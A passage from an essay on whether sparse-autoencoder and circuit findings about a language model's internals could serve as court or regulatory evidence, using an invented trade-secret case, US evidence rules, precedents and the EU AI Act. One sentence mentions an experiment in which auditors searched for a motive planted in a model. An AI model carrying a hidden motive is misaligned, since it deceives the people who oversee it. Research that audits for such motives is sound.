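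A second working explanation doesn't necessarily disprove the first. If the manufacturer has to show only that rivalry between the companies contributed to the false finding, the vendor cannot rebut that by finding a circuit that doesn't include rivalry. The vendor would have to show that changing the rivalry feature makes no difference, even when other features are too weak to compensate.

### Sparse autoencoders trained twice

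Training an SAE starts from random numbers, and different starting numbers can lead to different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same part of Llama 3 8B with the same data. In SAEs with 131,000 features each, only 30% of the features were shared. They concluded that an SAE gives a useful way of dividing up activations, not a list of the features the model truly uses.

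Later work found that stability depends heavily on how many features an SAE keeps per activation. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three SAEs on the tiny model Pythia-70m at each of three settings, keeping the 64, 128 or 256 strongest features. About 64% of features reappeared in both of the other SAEs when each kept 64. The share was 56% with 128 and 3% with 256, though most features in the SAEs that kept 256 were rarely or never active.

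These percentages depend on what counts as the same feature. Lim and colleagues required a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, which allows two directions to be up to about 46 degrees apart. At the first two settings, the matched features were still usually active on the same words, with a median correlation of 0.90. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026), which tests a way of training more consistent SAEs, also uses a stricter count that requires the encoder weights to match too.

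The features that do not reappear may matter less. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and found that most features were either stable, reappearing in nearly all of the other SAEs, or unstable, reappearing in almost none. Removing stable features harmed the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Unstable features also tended to respond to punctuation or fragments of words.

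However, the unstable features as a group covered much the same region of the activations in every SAE. SAEs seem to divide this region into different features, much as two surveyors can map the same field accurately using axes that point in different directions. The difference between "could have" and "did" might therefore lie in a region that both experts' SAEs cover, though only one SAE has a single feature for it.

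There are now easier ways to find stable features. Lim and colleagues predicted stability from six measurements of a single SAE, with an AUC of 0.87, so an auditor could screen features without training a second SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several SAEs and built a new SAE from the features that reappeared most often. It reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary SAE.

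### Features that miss cases

Two experts may also disagree because a feature is inactive where its label implies it should be active. One cause is absorption, which *A is for Absorption* (2024) attributes to training SAEs to be sparse. Suppose a passage about dismantling a pump contributes one unit of "reverse engineering" and one unit of "pumps", in directions at right angles. Under the standard SAE loss, two separate features of strength 1 incur a penalty of $2\lambda$. A single feature that combines the two directions can reconstruct the same activation with a strength of $\sqrt{2}$, which reduces the penalty to about $1.41\lambda$. Training therefore favors learning the combined feature and leaving the general "reverse engineering" feature off on such passages. An expert who looked only at the general feature would wrongly report that the model had not represented any reverse engineering.

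Features can also split. A small SAE may have one feature for reverse engineering, while a larger one has separate features for reverse-engineering machines, software and chemicals. Experts with SAEs of different sizes would then give different accounts of the same activations.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how often features miss relevant text. They gave a language model examples on which a feature was active, asked for similar passages, and checked whether the feature responded. Of 1,347 features in Gemma 2 2B that were easy to interpret, 82 missed at least half of the new passages and 23 missed at least 80%. Human raters judged 79% of the missed passages indistinguishable from the original examples, so poor passages don't explain most of the misses. The study excluded most features because they were rare or hard to test in short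 extracts, so the failure rate for all features could be higher. Larger sparse autoencoders did worse on average.

Auditors may also disagree about a feature's label, because the label depends on which examples they look at. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) instead use a feature's weights to calculate which words it recognises and which it makes more likely. Two auditors who use the same SAE and cut-offs would get the same result. Only about a quarter of Gemma-2 features pointed to a clear group of output words, and that share depends on the cut-offs. But in at least 88% of pairs, ablating a feature that met the cut-offs changed the expected word's score more than ablating a comparable feature did.

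An auditor who only wants to detect a known legal factor could avoid most of these problems by using an ordinary logistic regression probe. With the same passages and a standard penalty on large weights, such a probe has one best solution, so the random seed makes no difference. The auditor would probably lose little accuracy. Kantamneni and colleagues used validation data to choose the best method for each of 113 tasks. They chose an SAE-based probe for only 14, and including SAE-based probes among the options slightly lowered average performance.

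### What a shared protocol would settle

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the field develop shared audit standards. Two peer-reviewed papers had given contradictory accounts of how networks perform the same mathematical operations. A third paper found that both were partly right but had used methods that made their results impossible to compare. Lan and colleagues want researchers to publish replications, failed experiments and criticisms on a common platform, and to turn what they learn into guidelines that anyone can challenge and revise.

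Their worked example is an imaginary audit of a model that flags possible heart attacks. The original study measured only the probability of the word "urgent", and the auditors reject its conclusion after comparing "urgent" with "non urgent". An expert could make the same mistake in the pump case. Suppose changing a feature raises the probability of "dismiss" from 30% to 45%, so the feature seems to favour the rival. If the probability of "uphold" has also risen, from 20% to 30%, then "dismiss" is still 1.5 times as likely as "uphold". The change has made both answers more likely in the same proportion.

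A shared protocol could also settle a dispute over what should replace a neuron's activation. Yavuz set 12 neurons to zero in a small Qwen model, and the model's preference for the right answer to questions about capital cities fell by 27%. Zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But when he replaced the 12 neurons' activations with values from other questions about capitals, the preference hardly changed. The neurons had nearly the same activations for every question, so they probably carried nothing specific to Paris or Stockholm. An expert who only zeroed them would have reported an important mechanism, while one who only substituted values would have reported none. A rule requiring both tests would lead them to the same, more accurate conclusion.

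*CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) proposes trying a range of threshold settings and sorting connections by how many settings each one survives. Connections that survive every setting form a core, those that survive at least half are alternatives worth reporting alongside it, and the rest are rejected. Nine settings produced circuits with an average overlap of about a third, and their common core was roughly 40 times smaller than all nine combined. Copying activations into the core's components still changed answers much more than copying them into random components. This method would help with only part of the problem, since fixing the threshold in Mahale's study left 70.7% disagreement.

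| Why the experts disagree | What a protocol could require | What could remain in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Different model versions, code or prompts | Both sides use and archive the same ones | Nothing |
| Different metrics | A comparison of "dismiss" with "uphold" | Little, because this fits the legal question |
| Different replacement values | Zeros, and values from comparable files | What counts as a comparable file |
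| Different thresholds | How many settings each connection survives | Whether connections outside the core matter |
| Different SAEs | Features that reappear across training runs | Distinctions that only one SAE isolates |
| Differently worded files | Tests on several wordings | Whether the model handles each wording differently |
| Two circuits that both work | Each expert tests the other's circuit | Possibly everything, since both may be right |

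The evidence on whether wording changes a finding is mixed. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-2 small used two almost separate circuits for differently worded versions of a grammar task. The groups of neurons Yavuz studied had similar effects when he rephrased a question. If Wu and colleagues are right, no protocol could list every wording that matters, and an expert could report results only for the wordings tested.

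If a protocol fixed all seven of Mahale's choices, every analyst would report the same finding, but their agreement would not show whether it was true. A useful protocol would standardise the choices that have a better and a worse answer, and require experts to vary the rest. Lan and colleagues warn that nobody should rely on audit standards before testing them in practice, and that a study that passes an audit may still be wrong. They also built a simple tool that uses a language model to check whether a written explanation reports the necessary evidence, though it does not check whether the experiments were sound. In one example, the tool passed the explanation of a circuit on eight of ten points but found no tests with other random seeds or other ways of breaking ties.

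The two experts at the pump hearing might do better to agree on a narrower statement. Suppose both repeat the invented audit of the rivalry feature K and find that lowering K reduces the false findings from 40 to about 14 in the same 100 files. They could sign a joint statement of that result even if they still disagreed about the rest of the circuit. But if the vendor's expert had trained a different SAE, that SAE might contain no feature like K. The expert could then check the result only with the manufacturer's SAE.

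## Whether a court would admit evidence from inside a model

Premise 6 is that courts and regulators could obtain a finding about a model's internals and accept it. Suppose the two experts in the pump case have signed their joint statement that lowering feature K (rivalry between companies) prevents many of the false findings of reverse engineering. The manufacturer now sues the tool's vendor in a US federal court, alleging that it lost the case because of a defect in the tool.

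### Evidence from a model and evidence about a model

A party might offer a model's output to prove something about the world. For example, the rival could ask a language model to compare the two companies' calibration methods and show the jury the model's conclusion that the methods differ. The court would then have to ask whether the model is good at such comparisons.

An internal audit is evidence about the model itself. The manufacturer's expert would testify that K contributes to false findings, and the vendor's lawyers could cross-examine her about how she chose K and what she compared it with. The reliability requirement applies to her methods rather than to the model she studied.

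The two can overlap, because auditors often have a language model label features or grade drafts. US courts can already use the ordinary rule for expert testimony to examine AI that a testifying expert relied on, according to Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*. Jesse Furman, a federal judge, chairs that committee, which drafts changes to the federal rules of evidence. If a language model had supplied K's label, the expert would have to defend the label as well as the experiment.

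### Rule 702 and the Daubert factors

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 governs expert testimony. The party that calls an expert must show that, more likely than not:

- the expert's knowledge will help the judge or jury;
- the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
- it is the product of reliable principles and methods;
- the expert's opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the facts of the case.

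Judges assess reliability with factors from Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals (1993). Many courts had previously followed Frye v. United States (1923), which excluded an early lie-detector test because scientists had not generally accepted it. In Daubert, the Supreme Court made general acceptance one consideration among several. A judge should also ask whether the method can be tested and has been, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it errs, and whether standards control its use. The testimony must also fit the case, meaning it must help resolve a question in dispute.

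Judges apply the factors flexibly and do not decide whether the expert is right. The Court expected lawyers to challenge shaky but admissible evidence through cross-examination and opposing witnesses. Some states, including New York and Illinois, still use general acceptance as the main test, which would make a new method harder to introduce there.

### The audit of K under each factor

The manufacturer's expert would do best on testing. She wrote down a hypothesis that could fail, tested it on files she had not used to choose K, and compared K with 20 control features. A list of the features most active on the manufacturer's file would do much worse, because activity alone doesn't show that a feature affected the draft.

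An error rate would be harder to supply. The 5% probability that K would beat all 20 controls by luck accounts only for chance within one experiment, not for errors caused by the choice of SAE, threshold or comparison files. Mahale found that such choices can produce contradictory findings about the same model.

To measure how often the whole procedure blames the wrong feature, researchers would need models in which they already knew the cause. Imagine that they trained 100 models in which a suspected feature really caused the error and 100 in which a similar feature was decodable but had no effect. Suppose the audit confirmed 80 of the real causes and 5 of the false ones. In that test, 5 of the 85 confirmed findings would be wrong, or about 6%. But if only one in ten of the features that experts suspect in practice were a real cause, the share of confirmed findings that were wrong would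 be

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.9}{0.05 \times 0.9 + 0.80 \times 0.1} = 36\%$$

No study of this kind seems to exist for legal drafts. Anthropic's experiment with a hidden motive comes closest, but its success rate measures only how often an auditor found the planted motive, so it doesn't show how often an audit would wrongly identify a feature as the cause.

There are also no professional standards for how large an effect must be or which controls an auditor must run, although Lan and colleagues have proposed a way to develop them. The expert's decision rule helps because she fixed it in advance, but the vendor could still ask why she required 15 fewer false findings rather than 25.

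Researchers have published a great deal on SAEs, which helps show that the method has been peer reviewed. But nobody outside the lawsuit will have reviewed an SAE that the expert trained for it. The vendor's lawyers could also draw on the literature to ask whether she knew that partly random SAEs scored almost as well as trained ones in tests by Korznikov and colleagues, and whether she had made that comparison herself.

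General acceptance depends on how she words her opinion. If removing a component changed an output and removing comparable components didn't, few researchers would dispute that the output depended on that component, but many would reject the claim that SAE features are the units in which a model works. She would be safer claiming only that lowering K prevents many of the false findings.

The Daubert opinion illustrates fit with the phases of the moon. An expert on them could help a jury decide whether a night was dark, but not whether someone behaved irrationally that night. Similarly, a result from 100 files fits the claim that the tool has a defect, but it fits less well with the claim that the defect made this manufacturer lose its case, because K may have had no effect on that draft. In General Electric v. Joiner (1997), the Supreme Court allowed judges to exclude an opinion when the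 gap between the data and the conclusion is too wide. The expert would probably need repeated runs of the manufacturer's own file on the version of the model that the tribunal used.

A judge could therefore reasonably admit the before-and-after counts and exclude a circuit diagram that claimed to show the model's reasoning. Rule 403 also allows a judge to exclude evidence if the danger of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its probative value. A neat diagram of features leading to the word "dismiss" might persuade jurors more than the underlying experiment justifies. The manufacturer would also find it easier to present a paired test of the tool's outputs, which needs no SAE and produces familiar statistics. A judge would want to know what evidence about activations added to such a test before hearing days of testimony about it.

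### What draft Rule 707 would require

Rule 702 applies to witnesses, so it does not clearly apply when a party offers an AI system's conclusion without an expert, for instance through a technician who ran a facial recognition program without knowing how it works. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules proposed a new Rule 707 to cover such evidence and released it for public comment in August 2025. The committee held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026).

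The first version covered "machine-generated" evidence, a term that most commentators thought too broad. The version in Furman's May 2026 report covers products of artificial intelligence that would be subject to Rule 702 if a witness testified to them. The party offering such evidence would have to give the other side reasonable notice and meet requirements that closely follow Rule 702. It would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, though a court could rely on other proof in exceptional circumstances.

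This rule would apply to the rival's comparison of calibration methods if the rival offered it without an expert. It would not apply to the manufacturer's expert, because her testimony falls under Rule 702. It also would not apply to the tribunal's use of the original draft, because the tribunal used the draft as advice and nobody offered it as evidence.

A draft committee note lists lack of interpretability among the reliability problems judges should look for, along with analytical errors, biased data and use of a system for purposes its makers did not intend. Under the note, judges should consider whether the training data represent the population in the case and whether someone has validated the system in sufficiently similar circumstances. They should also consider what records the system keeps, whether anyone can reproduce the output, and whether independent evaluators and the opposing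 party have access. The opposing party should receive enough information about how and why the process works, much as it would from a human expert.

The note then turns to systems that nobody can explain because, in its words, the machine has "developed the ability to program itself". This loosely describes training, in which a procedure that engineers chose adjusts the model's weights. In most such cases, the note says, a judge should find that the party has not shown the process to be reliable. But the party may overcome this by having an expert describe how the machine was trained and by showing, for example through validation studies, that its error rate is low.

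Richard Sullivan, an appeals court judge who sat on the committee until September 2026, described the same difficulty in November 2024. In Law360's *Judiciary Advisers Back Development Of AI Evidence Rules*, he said that a machine no witness can explain may still be reliable, but that courts could not put it through the traditional Daubert analysis.

### What a validation study leaves to explain

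Under this note, a party with a good validation study would hardly need mechanistic evidence. The exception makes sense because courts care whether a conclusion is accurate, and a count of errors on similar cases measures that more directly than a list of features. An expert might also misuse a list of features to make a system seem better explained than it is. SAE features can account for part of an output while leaving out the distinction that matters, and the note doesn't specify how complete an explanation has to be.

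Mechanistic evidence could still help a party dispute whether the validation study resembles the case. Suppose a vendor has tested its tool on 1,000 trade-secret files and found 20 false findings of reverse engineering, an error rate of 2%. In 40 of the files, the parties are competitors and someone could have taken the product apart but nobody did. If 16 of the errors came from those files, the two groups would look like this:

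| Files in the invented validation study | Number | False findings | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitors, possible reverse engineering only | 40 | 16 | 40% |
| All others | 960 | 4 | 0.4% |
| Total | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |

The 2% figure would be badly misleading in the pump case. An audit that pointed to K could lead the manufacturer's lawyers to sort the files this way, but then the count of errors would be enough, and they would not have to mention K to the judge.

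The party offering the output could argue the reverse, that its file activates the same features as files on which the tool did well. No one has shown that shared features predict similar accuracy in legal work, so a court would have good reason to ask for a validation study of that claim too.

Some legal questions, such as close appeals on which judges divide, have no agreed answer, so a model's errors on them can't be counted. A validation study could report how often the model agreed with one group of lawyers, but this would not be an error rate in the usual sense. Feature-level evidence would not solve the problem either, since knowing what moved the model towards one side doesn't show that this side should have won. Under the draft rule, a judge would probably exclude a model's opinion on such a question.

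Even if a court admitted an AI output, the opponent could attack it in front of the jury. Furman's draft note mentions using reports, data and expert testimony to do this, as well as evidence that the system has contradicted itself. A lawyer could run the same file 20 times and show the jury the runs that gave the opposite answer. An expert on the model's internals could also testify at this stage, though her testimony would still have to satisfy Rule 702.

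### Objections and the October meeting

The American Bar Association called Rule 707 redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) argued that the rule's original text would encourage parties to offer unreliable AI evidence. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley who advised the committee, answered a similar criticism by pointing out that parties can already offer AI evidence without an expert, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Roth seems right that this gap already exists, and the revised draft also reduces the danger of unreliable evidence by ordinarily requiring an expert.

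They also disagreed about whether the problem exists yet. In testimony published by U.S. Courts (2026), one witness said that a rule was not yet needed and that parties were unlikely to offer machine-generated output without an expert, partly because the technology is so technical. But the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties were already presenting AI evidence without an expert, especially in criminal cases.

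In May 2026, the committee decided not to seek a second round of comment on the revised Rule 707 and held it for further study. It planned an autumn session with technology experts to consider whether any rule was needed, as LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* also notes. The committee met in Boston on 15 October. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an opening panel on deepfakes that included staff from OpenAI and Meta, but does not mention a decision on the rule.

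No published account of that meeting seems to report a vote on Rule 707, so the rule's formal status appears unchanged since May. Its prospects are poor. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules project. The committee that supervises the evidence committee next meets on 5 January 2027, according to PolicyRisk's *Judicial Committee Schedules Another Meeting on Evidence Rules*. Work could resume, but Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

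Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, proposes using the hearsay rule instead. His article's abstract, reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), gives the example of a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. No rule squarely prevents this testimony. If a person had told the officer the same thing, the officer generally could not repeat it to prove the defendant's guilt. Bellin would extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI and let courts use the existing exceptions to decide which to admit.

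Furman's report also concludes that the current hearsay rule probably doesn't cover AI output, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. Bellin could reply that this is a reason to change the rule and exclude the officer's testimony. His proposal might also create a use for internal evidence. When a court admits an absent person's hearsay, the opponent may attack that person's credibility as if they had testified. If courts treated a model the same way, an expert could offer the K result as evidence of the model's bias.

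### The closest precedents

As of early December 2026, no party in a reported case seems to have offered features, circuits or similar findings from inside a language model as evidence. Courts have come closest in copyright disputes about whether a model's weights contain copies of protected works. In Getty Images v. Stability AI (2025), the High Court in London held that an image generator's weights were not an infringing copy because they did not store the pictures. A week later, a court in Munich ruled against OpenAI in a case about song lyrics. The court found that the model had memorised the lyrics, based on its responses to simple prompts. Neither ruling depended on an analysis of features.

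Two American cases suggest how courts might approach such evidence. State v. Pickett (2021) concerned access to a program's internals, and United States v. Semrau (2012) an expert's claim to detect deception from brain activity.

Corey Pickett faced a murder charge in New Jersey. The prosecution relied on TrueAllele, a program that calculates how strongly a mixture of several people's DNA points to a particular suspect. Pickett's lawyers wanted their experts to examine its source code. Cybergenetics, the developer, offered supervised viewing on restrictive terms, including $1 million in liability for mishandling its secrets. It also said that reading all 170,000 lines at ten lines an hour would take eight and a half years.

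The appeals court ordered disclosure under a protective order, which limits who may see confidential material and what they may do with it. It told judges to consider the expert support for a request, how specific the request is, what safeguards are available, and any other relevant facts. Pickett's defence could cite coding errors that reviewers had found in similar DNA programs. The defence was entitled to test the program independently, even though the company had done its own validation studies.

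A party seeking a model's weights could borrow much of this argument, but weights are harder to check than source code. A programmer can compare a line of TrueAllele's code with the statistical method it is supposed to carry out. No document specifies what each of a model's billions of weights should be, and reading them one by one would explain nothing. The manufacturer would therefore have to ask to run and alter the model, not just to read a file. Pickett also needed the code to defend himself against a criminal charge, and a company suing for money could not rely on a criminal defendant's rights.

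Lorne Semrau was a psychologist accused of defrauding health insurance programmes. To show that he had billed in good faith, he offered brain scans by Steven Laken, whose company sold lie detection based on functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow in the brain. One of the first two scans suggested that Semrau was telling the truth, and the other that he was lying. Laken attributed the second result to fatigue and ran a third scan, which suggested that Semrau was telling the truth.

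The trial court excluded the scans and the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed. Laken reported accuracy of 86% to 97% in laboratory studies, though accuracy in one later study was 71%. Volunteers in those studies were mostly told to lie about harmless matters, and nobody knew the error rate for people with their freedom at stake. Semrau, at 63, was also older than the people in Laken's studies. Scientists accepted fMRI for studying the brain but had not accepted it for detecting lies in court. Laken could not say whether Semrau had answered any particular question truthfully, only that he had been truthful overall.

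The vendor's lawyers could raise similar objections to an SAE audit. Like the fMRI lie detection in Semrau, SAEs are a research tool with a new forensic purpose, and they have mostly been tested on tasks simpler than the one in court. Laken could give an opinion only on Semrau's overall truthfulness, and an average over 100 files likewise cannot explain one draft. An expert who repeated an audit until K passed would also look much like Laken, who added a third scan.

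Auditors have more experimental control over a model than Laken had over Semrau's brain, so the comparison fails on that point. Laken could observe Semrau's brain but could not lower one pattern of activity and see whether Semrau answered differently. An auditor can do this to a model thousands of times, with random controls, and the vendor can repeat the experiment on an identical copy. Researchers can also plant a known cause in a model, which would let them measure the error rate that was missing in the Semrau case. The scans were also meant to support a defendant's credibility, which jurors normally judge for themselves, whereas jurors have no ordinary experience of judging how K affects a draft.

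### Getting access to the weights

An expert needs access to the model to run the audit. In US civil cases, parties can generally demand information that is relevant to a claim and proportionate to the needs of the case. Trade secrets are not absolutely protected, but a court can restrict disclosure or refuse it if less disclosure would be enough. The manufacturer should therefore ask for only the access its experiment requires.

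| Access | What the manufacturer's expert could do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries | Run paired files and repeat the original one | No view of K |
| The vendor runs the experiment | Specify the changes and receive the drafts | The expert has to trust the vendor's engineers |
| Work on the vendor's computers | Select K, alter it and run the controls | Supervisors may learn the manufacturer's legal strategy |
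| A copy of the weights | Run any experiment | Theft or a leak could be very costly to the developer |

The expert could probably audit K on the vendor's computers, taking away the drafts, the code and summary figures but leaving the weights there. The parties in copyright suits against OpenAI agreed to a similar arrangement in 2024, which let the authors' side inspect training data on a secured computer with no internet connection.

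The company that sold the tool may not hold the weights. A product like Learned Hand's combines models from several developers, so the manufacturer might have to serve subpoenas on companies that are not parties to the suit. Courts are supposed to protect those companies from undue burden. Once a developer retires the model version that wrote the draft, there may be nothing left to inspect, so the manufacturer should ask early for an order to preserve that version.

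Even if secrecy doesn't block the request, it could fail because of cost. No published SAE works for a closed commercial model, so the expert would have to train one on the developer's hardware. If the manufacturer's losses were modest, a judge could easily find the expense disproportionate and tell the manufacturer to use paired files instead.

If a vendor disobeyed an order to disclose its secret, a federal judge could treat the disputed fact as proved or bar the vendor from offering evidence on it. In Houston, the teachers never obtained the algorithm, but its secrecy allowed their claim to proceed.

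### Ontario and England

Ontario is preparing civil rules that separate acknowledged AI evidence from AI evidence that a party has not disclosed. *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) reports that a court could require a party that acknowledges AI evidence to identify the system, its training data, and its inputs and prompts, and to provide evidence that it is valid and reliable. Material that a court found to be undisclosed AI output would be presumptively inadmissible. Peter Lauwers, the appeals judge who chairs the rules committee, expected revised text in November 2026.

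The items on this list are mostly records and test results, which are much easier to produce than an analysis of activations. Prompts get special attention because their wording can distort an answer. Lauwers gives the example of asking an AI to compare an employee's productivity with that of colleagues, then asking about the employee's *lack* of productivity. Prompts may also reveal privileged legal strategy, so the draft doesn't require a party to disclose them in every case, but a judge may exclude the output if the party keeps them secret. The same approach could work for model internals. A court could let the developer keep its weights secret but refuse to admit an output that nobody outside the company had been able to test.

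Courts that trust a system too readily can convict people wrongly. For years, English courts presumed that a computer had worked properly unless someone produced evidence to the contrary. The Post Office used shortfalls recorded by its accounting system, Horizon, to prosecute people who ran its branches. In 2021, the Court of Appeal quashed 39 of the convictions. The Post Office had known of serious problems with Horizon and failed to disclose them.

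The Horizon defendants needed the Post Office's records of the system's faults, which ordinary disclosure could have given them. The pump manufacturer should likewise ask for the vendor's error reports and customer complaints before it asks for the weights. If the vendor's engineers had already recorded that the tool confuses "could have" with "did", that record would prove the defect more cheaply than the audit of K and might also prove that the vendor knew about it.

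## Whether such evidence meets regulatory and professional duties

Premise 6 also covers regulators and professional bodies. The pump manufacturer might complain to one of them instead of suing, and a vendor may have to meet regulatory requirements before it can sell its tool to courts. None of the main duties requires anyone to report on a model's features, though a feature-level explanation could help meet some of them.

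| Duty | Owed by | Owed to | Is a feature-level explanation needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make outputs interpretable and human oversight possible (AI Act, Articles 13 and 14) | Vendor | Court that uses the tool | No, but a validated one could help |
| Document the system (AI Act, Annex IV) | Vendor | Authorities | No, but the vendor could include one |
| Explain the AI's role in a decision (AI Act, Article 86) | Court | Person affected | No |
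| Explain an automated decision (GDPR, Article 15) | Organisation that uses the personal data | Individual affected | No, and few people would understand one |
| Check a filing | Lawyer | Court and client | Beside the point |
| Decide the case personally | Judge | Parties | Beside the point |

### Which legal tools count as high-risk

The European Union's AI Act attaches its heaviest duties to systems it classifies as high-risk. Most fall on the provider, the company that sells the system under its own name, and others fall on the deployer, the organisation that uses it. In the pump case, the provider would be the vendor and the deployer would be the tribunal. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that the Act also covers companies outside the EU if people use the system's output in the EU.

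The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, postponed them until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include use in courts, according to the European Parliament Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Courts that already have a tool may have until 2 August 2030, which the legal newsletter datalawgy, in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, gives as the final date for systems intended for public authorities.

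Point 8(a) of Annex III covers systems intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to facts. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), either kind of help is enough for a system to be covered, even if it never recommends an outcome. A tool that drafts rulings from the case file, like the pump tribunal's, is one of the clearest examples.

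The pump tribunal must also be a judicial authority, meaning an independent body set up by law that makes binding decisions. A competition authority acting as an administrative body would not count. Arbitrators and other private decision-makers fall under a separate part of point 8(a) if the outcome has legal effects for the parties. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) acknowledge that they are drafts and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

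Article 6(3) exempts some systems that would otherwise be high-risk. ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines* lists the four grounds: the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already completed, detects patterns in past decisions without influencing the human assessment, or does preparatory work. No exemption is available if the system profiles people, for example by predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. The Commission's examples, which also appear in the AI Act Service Desk's *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, include these:

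| Tool | Classification |
|---|---|
| Drafts a ruling from the case file | High-risk |
| Analyses the facts and suggests which precedents apply | High-risk |
| Searches case law by keyword | Outside point 8(a) |
| Builds a chronology from the evidence without evaluating it | Outside point 8(a) |
| Sorts new claims into types, such as contract or inheritance | Exempt |
| Sorts new claims and recommends whether the court should admit them | High-risk |
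| Checks a judge's finished draft for factual points it does not address | Exempt |

The error in the pump draft could also come from a tool outside these rules. If the tool produced a chronology that listed "rival reverse-engineers pump" as an event, the judge might copy the false finding into the ruling. The Commission could answer that the tool had drawn a conclusion and was therefore high-risk after all, but nobody would know this until someone noticed the mistake.

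A law firm's research tool normally falls outside point 8(a), because parties and their lawyers do not act on behalf of a court. The same is true of a party's expert, but a court-appointed expert may fall inside. If the rival's lawyers wrote their submissions with the same model that drafted the tribunal's advice, the high-risk rules would therefore apply only to the tribunal's tool. Law firms still have a lighter duty under Article 4, which now requires them to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. Before the July amendments, they had to ensure that staff understood it sufficiently.

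The Act classifies a tool by its intended purpose, which it defines by the provider's instructions, marketing and technical documents. General tools such as ChatGPT, or the legal assistant Harvey, are therefore not automatically high-risk, although DLA Piper (2026) reports that organisations regularly ask whether being usable for anything makes them so. A tool sold only to law firms would normally fall outside point 8(a), but advertising it to judges would probably bring it within that point. If a court decided on its own initiative to draft rulings with a general chatbot, Article 25 could make the court the provider, with all the provider's duties.

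### What the vendor owes the court and the authorities

Article 13 requires the vendor to make a high-risk system transparent enough for the court to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and known limitations. They must also describe, "where applicable", the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output. This seems to mean that a vendor must describe an explanation tool if the system has one, but need not build one.

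The duty fits a system that returns a score, because a judge needs to know what the score measures. It fits the pump draft less well, because the draft's sentence about reverse engineering is easy to understand but false. Linking each statement in the draft to the passage that supports it would help the judge more than a list of active features.

Under Article 14, the vendor must also design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limitations, interpret its output, override it, and stay alert to their own tendency to trust a machine too much. The article mentions interpretation tools as one means of doing this. A readout that warned the judge when the model might have confused F16 with F25 could be such a tool. But the vendor would have to validate it first, since even an accurate readout for a rare factor gives mostly false alarms. A judge who saw no warning might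 also check the draft less carefully.

The vendor must also prepare technical documentation that lets the authorities assess whether the system complies. Annex IV, point 2(b), requires "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms", and point 2(e) requires an assessment of the technical measures needed to help users interpret outputs. Mahale calls mechanistic interpretability the obvious source of such evidence. A vendor could include a circuit, but point 2(b) also covers design choices, what the system optimises for and the expected output quality. An engineer could meet it by describing which models the tool uses, how it finds documents and what instructions it gives the models. On current evidence, a vendor that filed a circuit would probably fail Mahale's filing criterion, because other defensible settings could produce a contradictory account.

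Annex IV separately requires test results, including accuracy measures and signed test reports. A count of false findings on trade-secret files would belong with these results. Small companies could already submit simplified documentation, and the July amendments extended this option to somewhat larger companies. This makes a detailed account of a model's internals even less likely.

The vendor of a court tool assesses its own compliance before selling it, and no outside body has to approve the result. A vendor that follows official technical standards is presumed to comply with the requirements those standards cover. But the only such standard for high-risk systems published by October 2026 covers quality management, according to the European Parliament Research Service. No official standard yet specifies what a good explanation of a legal draft would contain.

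### What the court owes the litigant

Article 86 lets people affected by certain decisions obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of the decision's main elements. This right applies when the decision is based on a high-risk system's output, has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person believes it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must provide the explanation, so the manufacturer would ask the tribunal, not the vendor.

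The tribunal could answer from its own records that the tool read the file and recommended dismissal, that the judge adopted the tool's finding of reverse engineering, and that this finding was the main ground for the ruling. The manufacturer would then know which sentence to compare with the file. The tribunal could not perform a duty to report on features, because it has no access to the weights.

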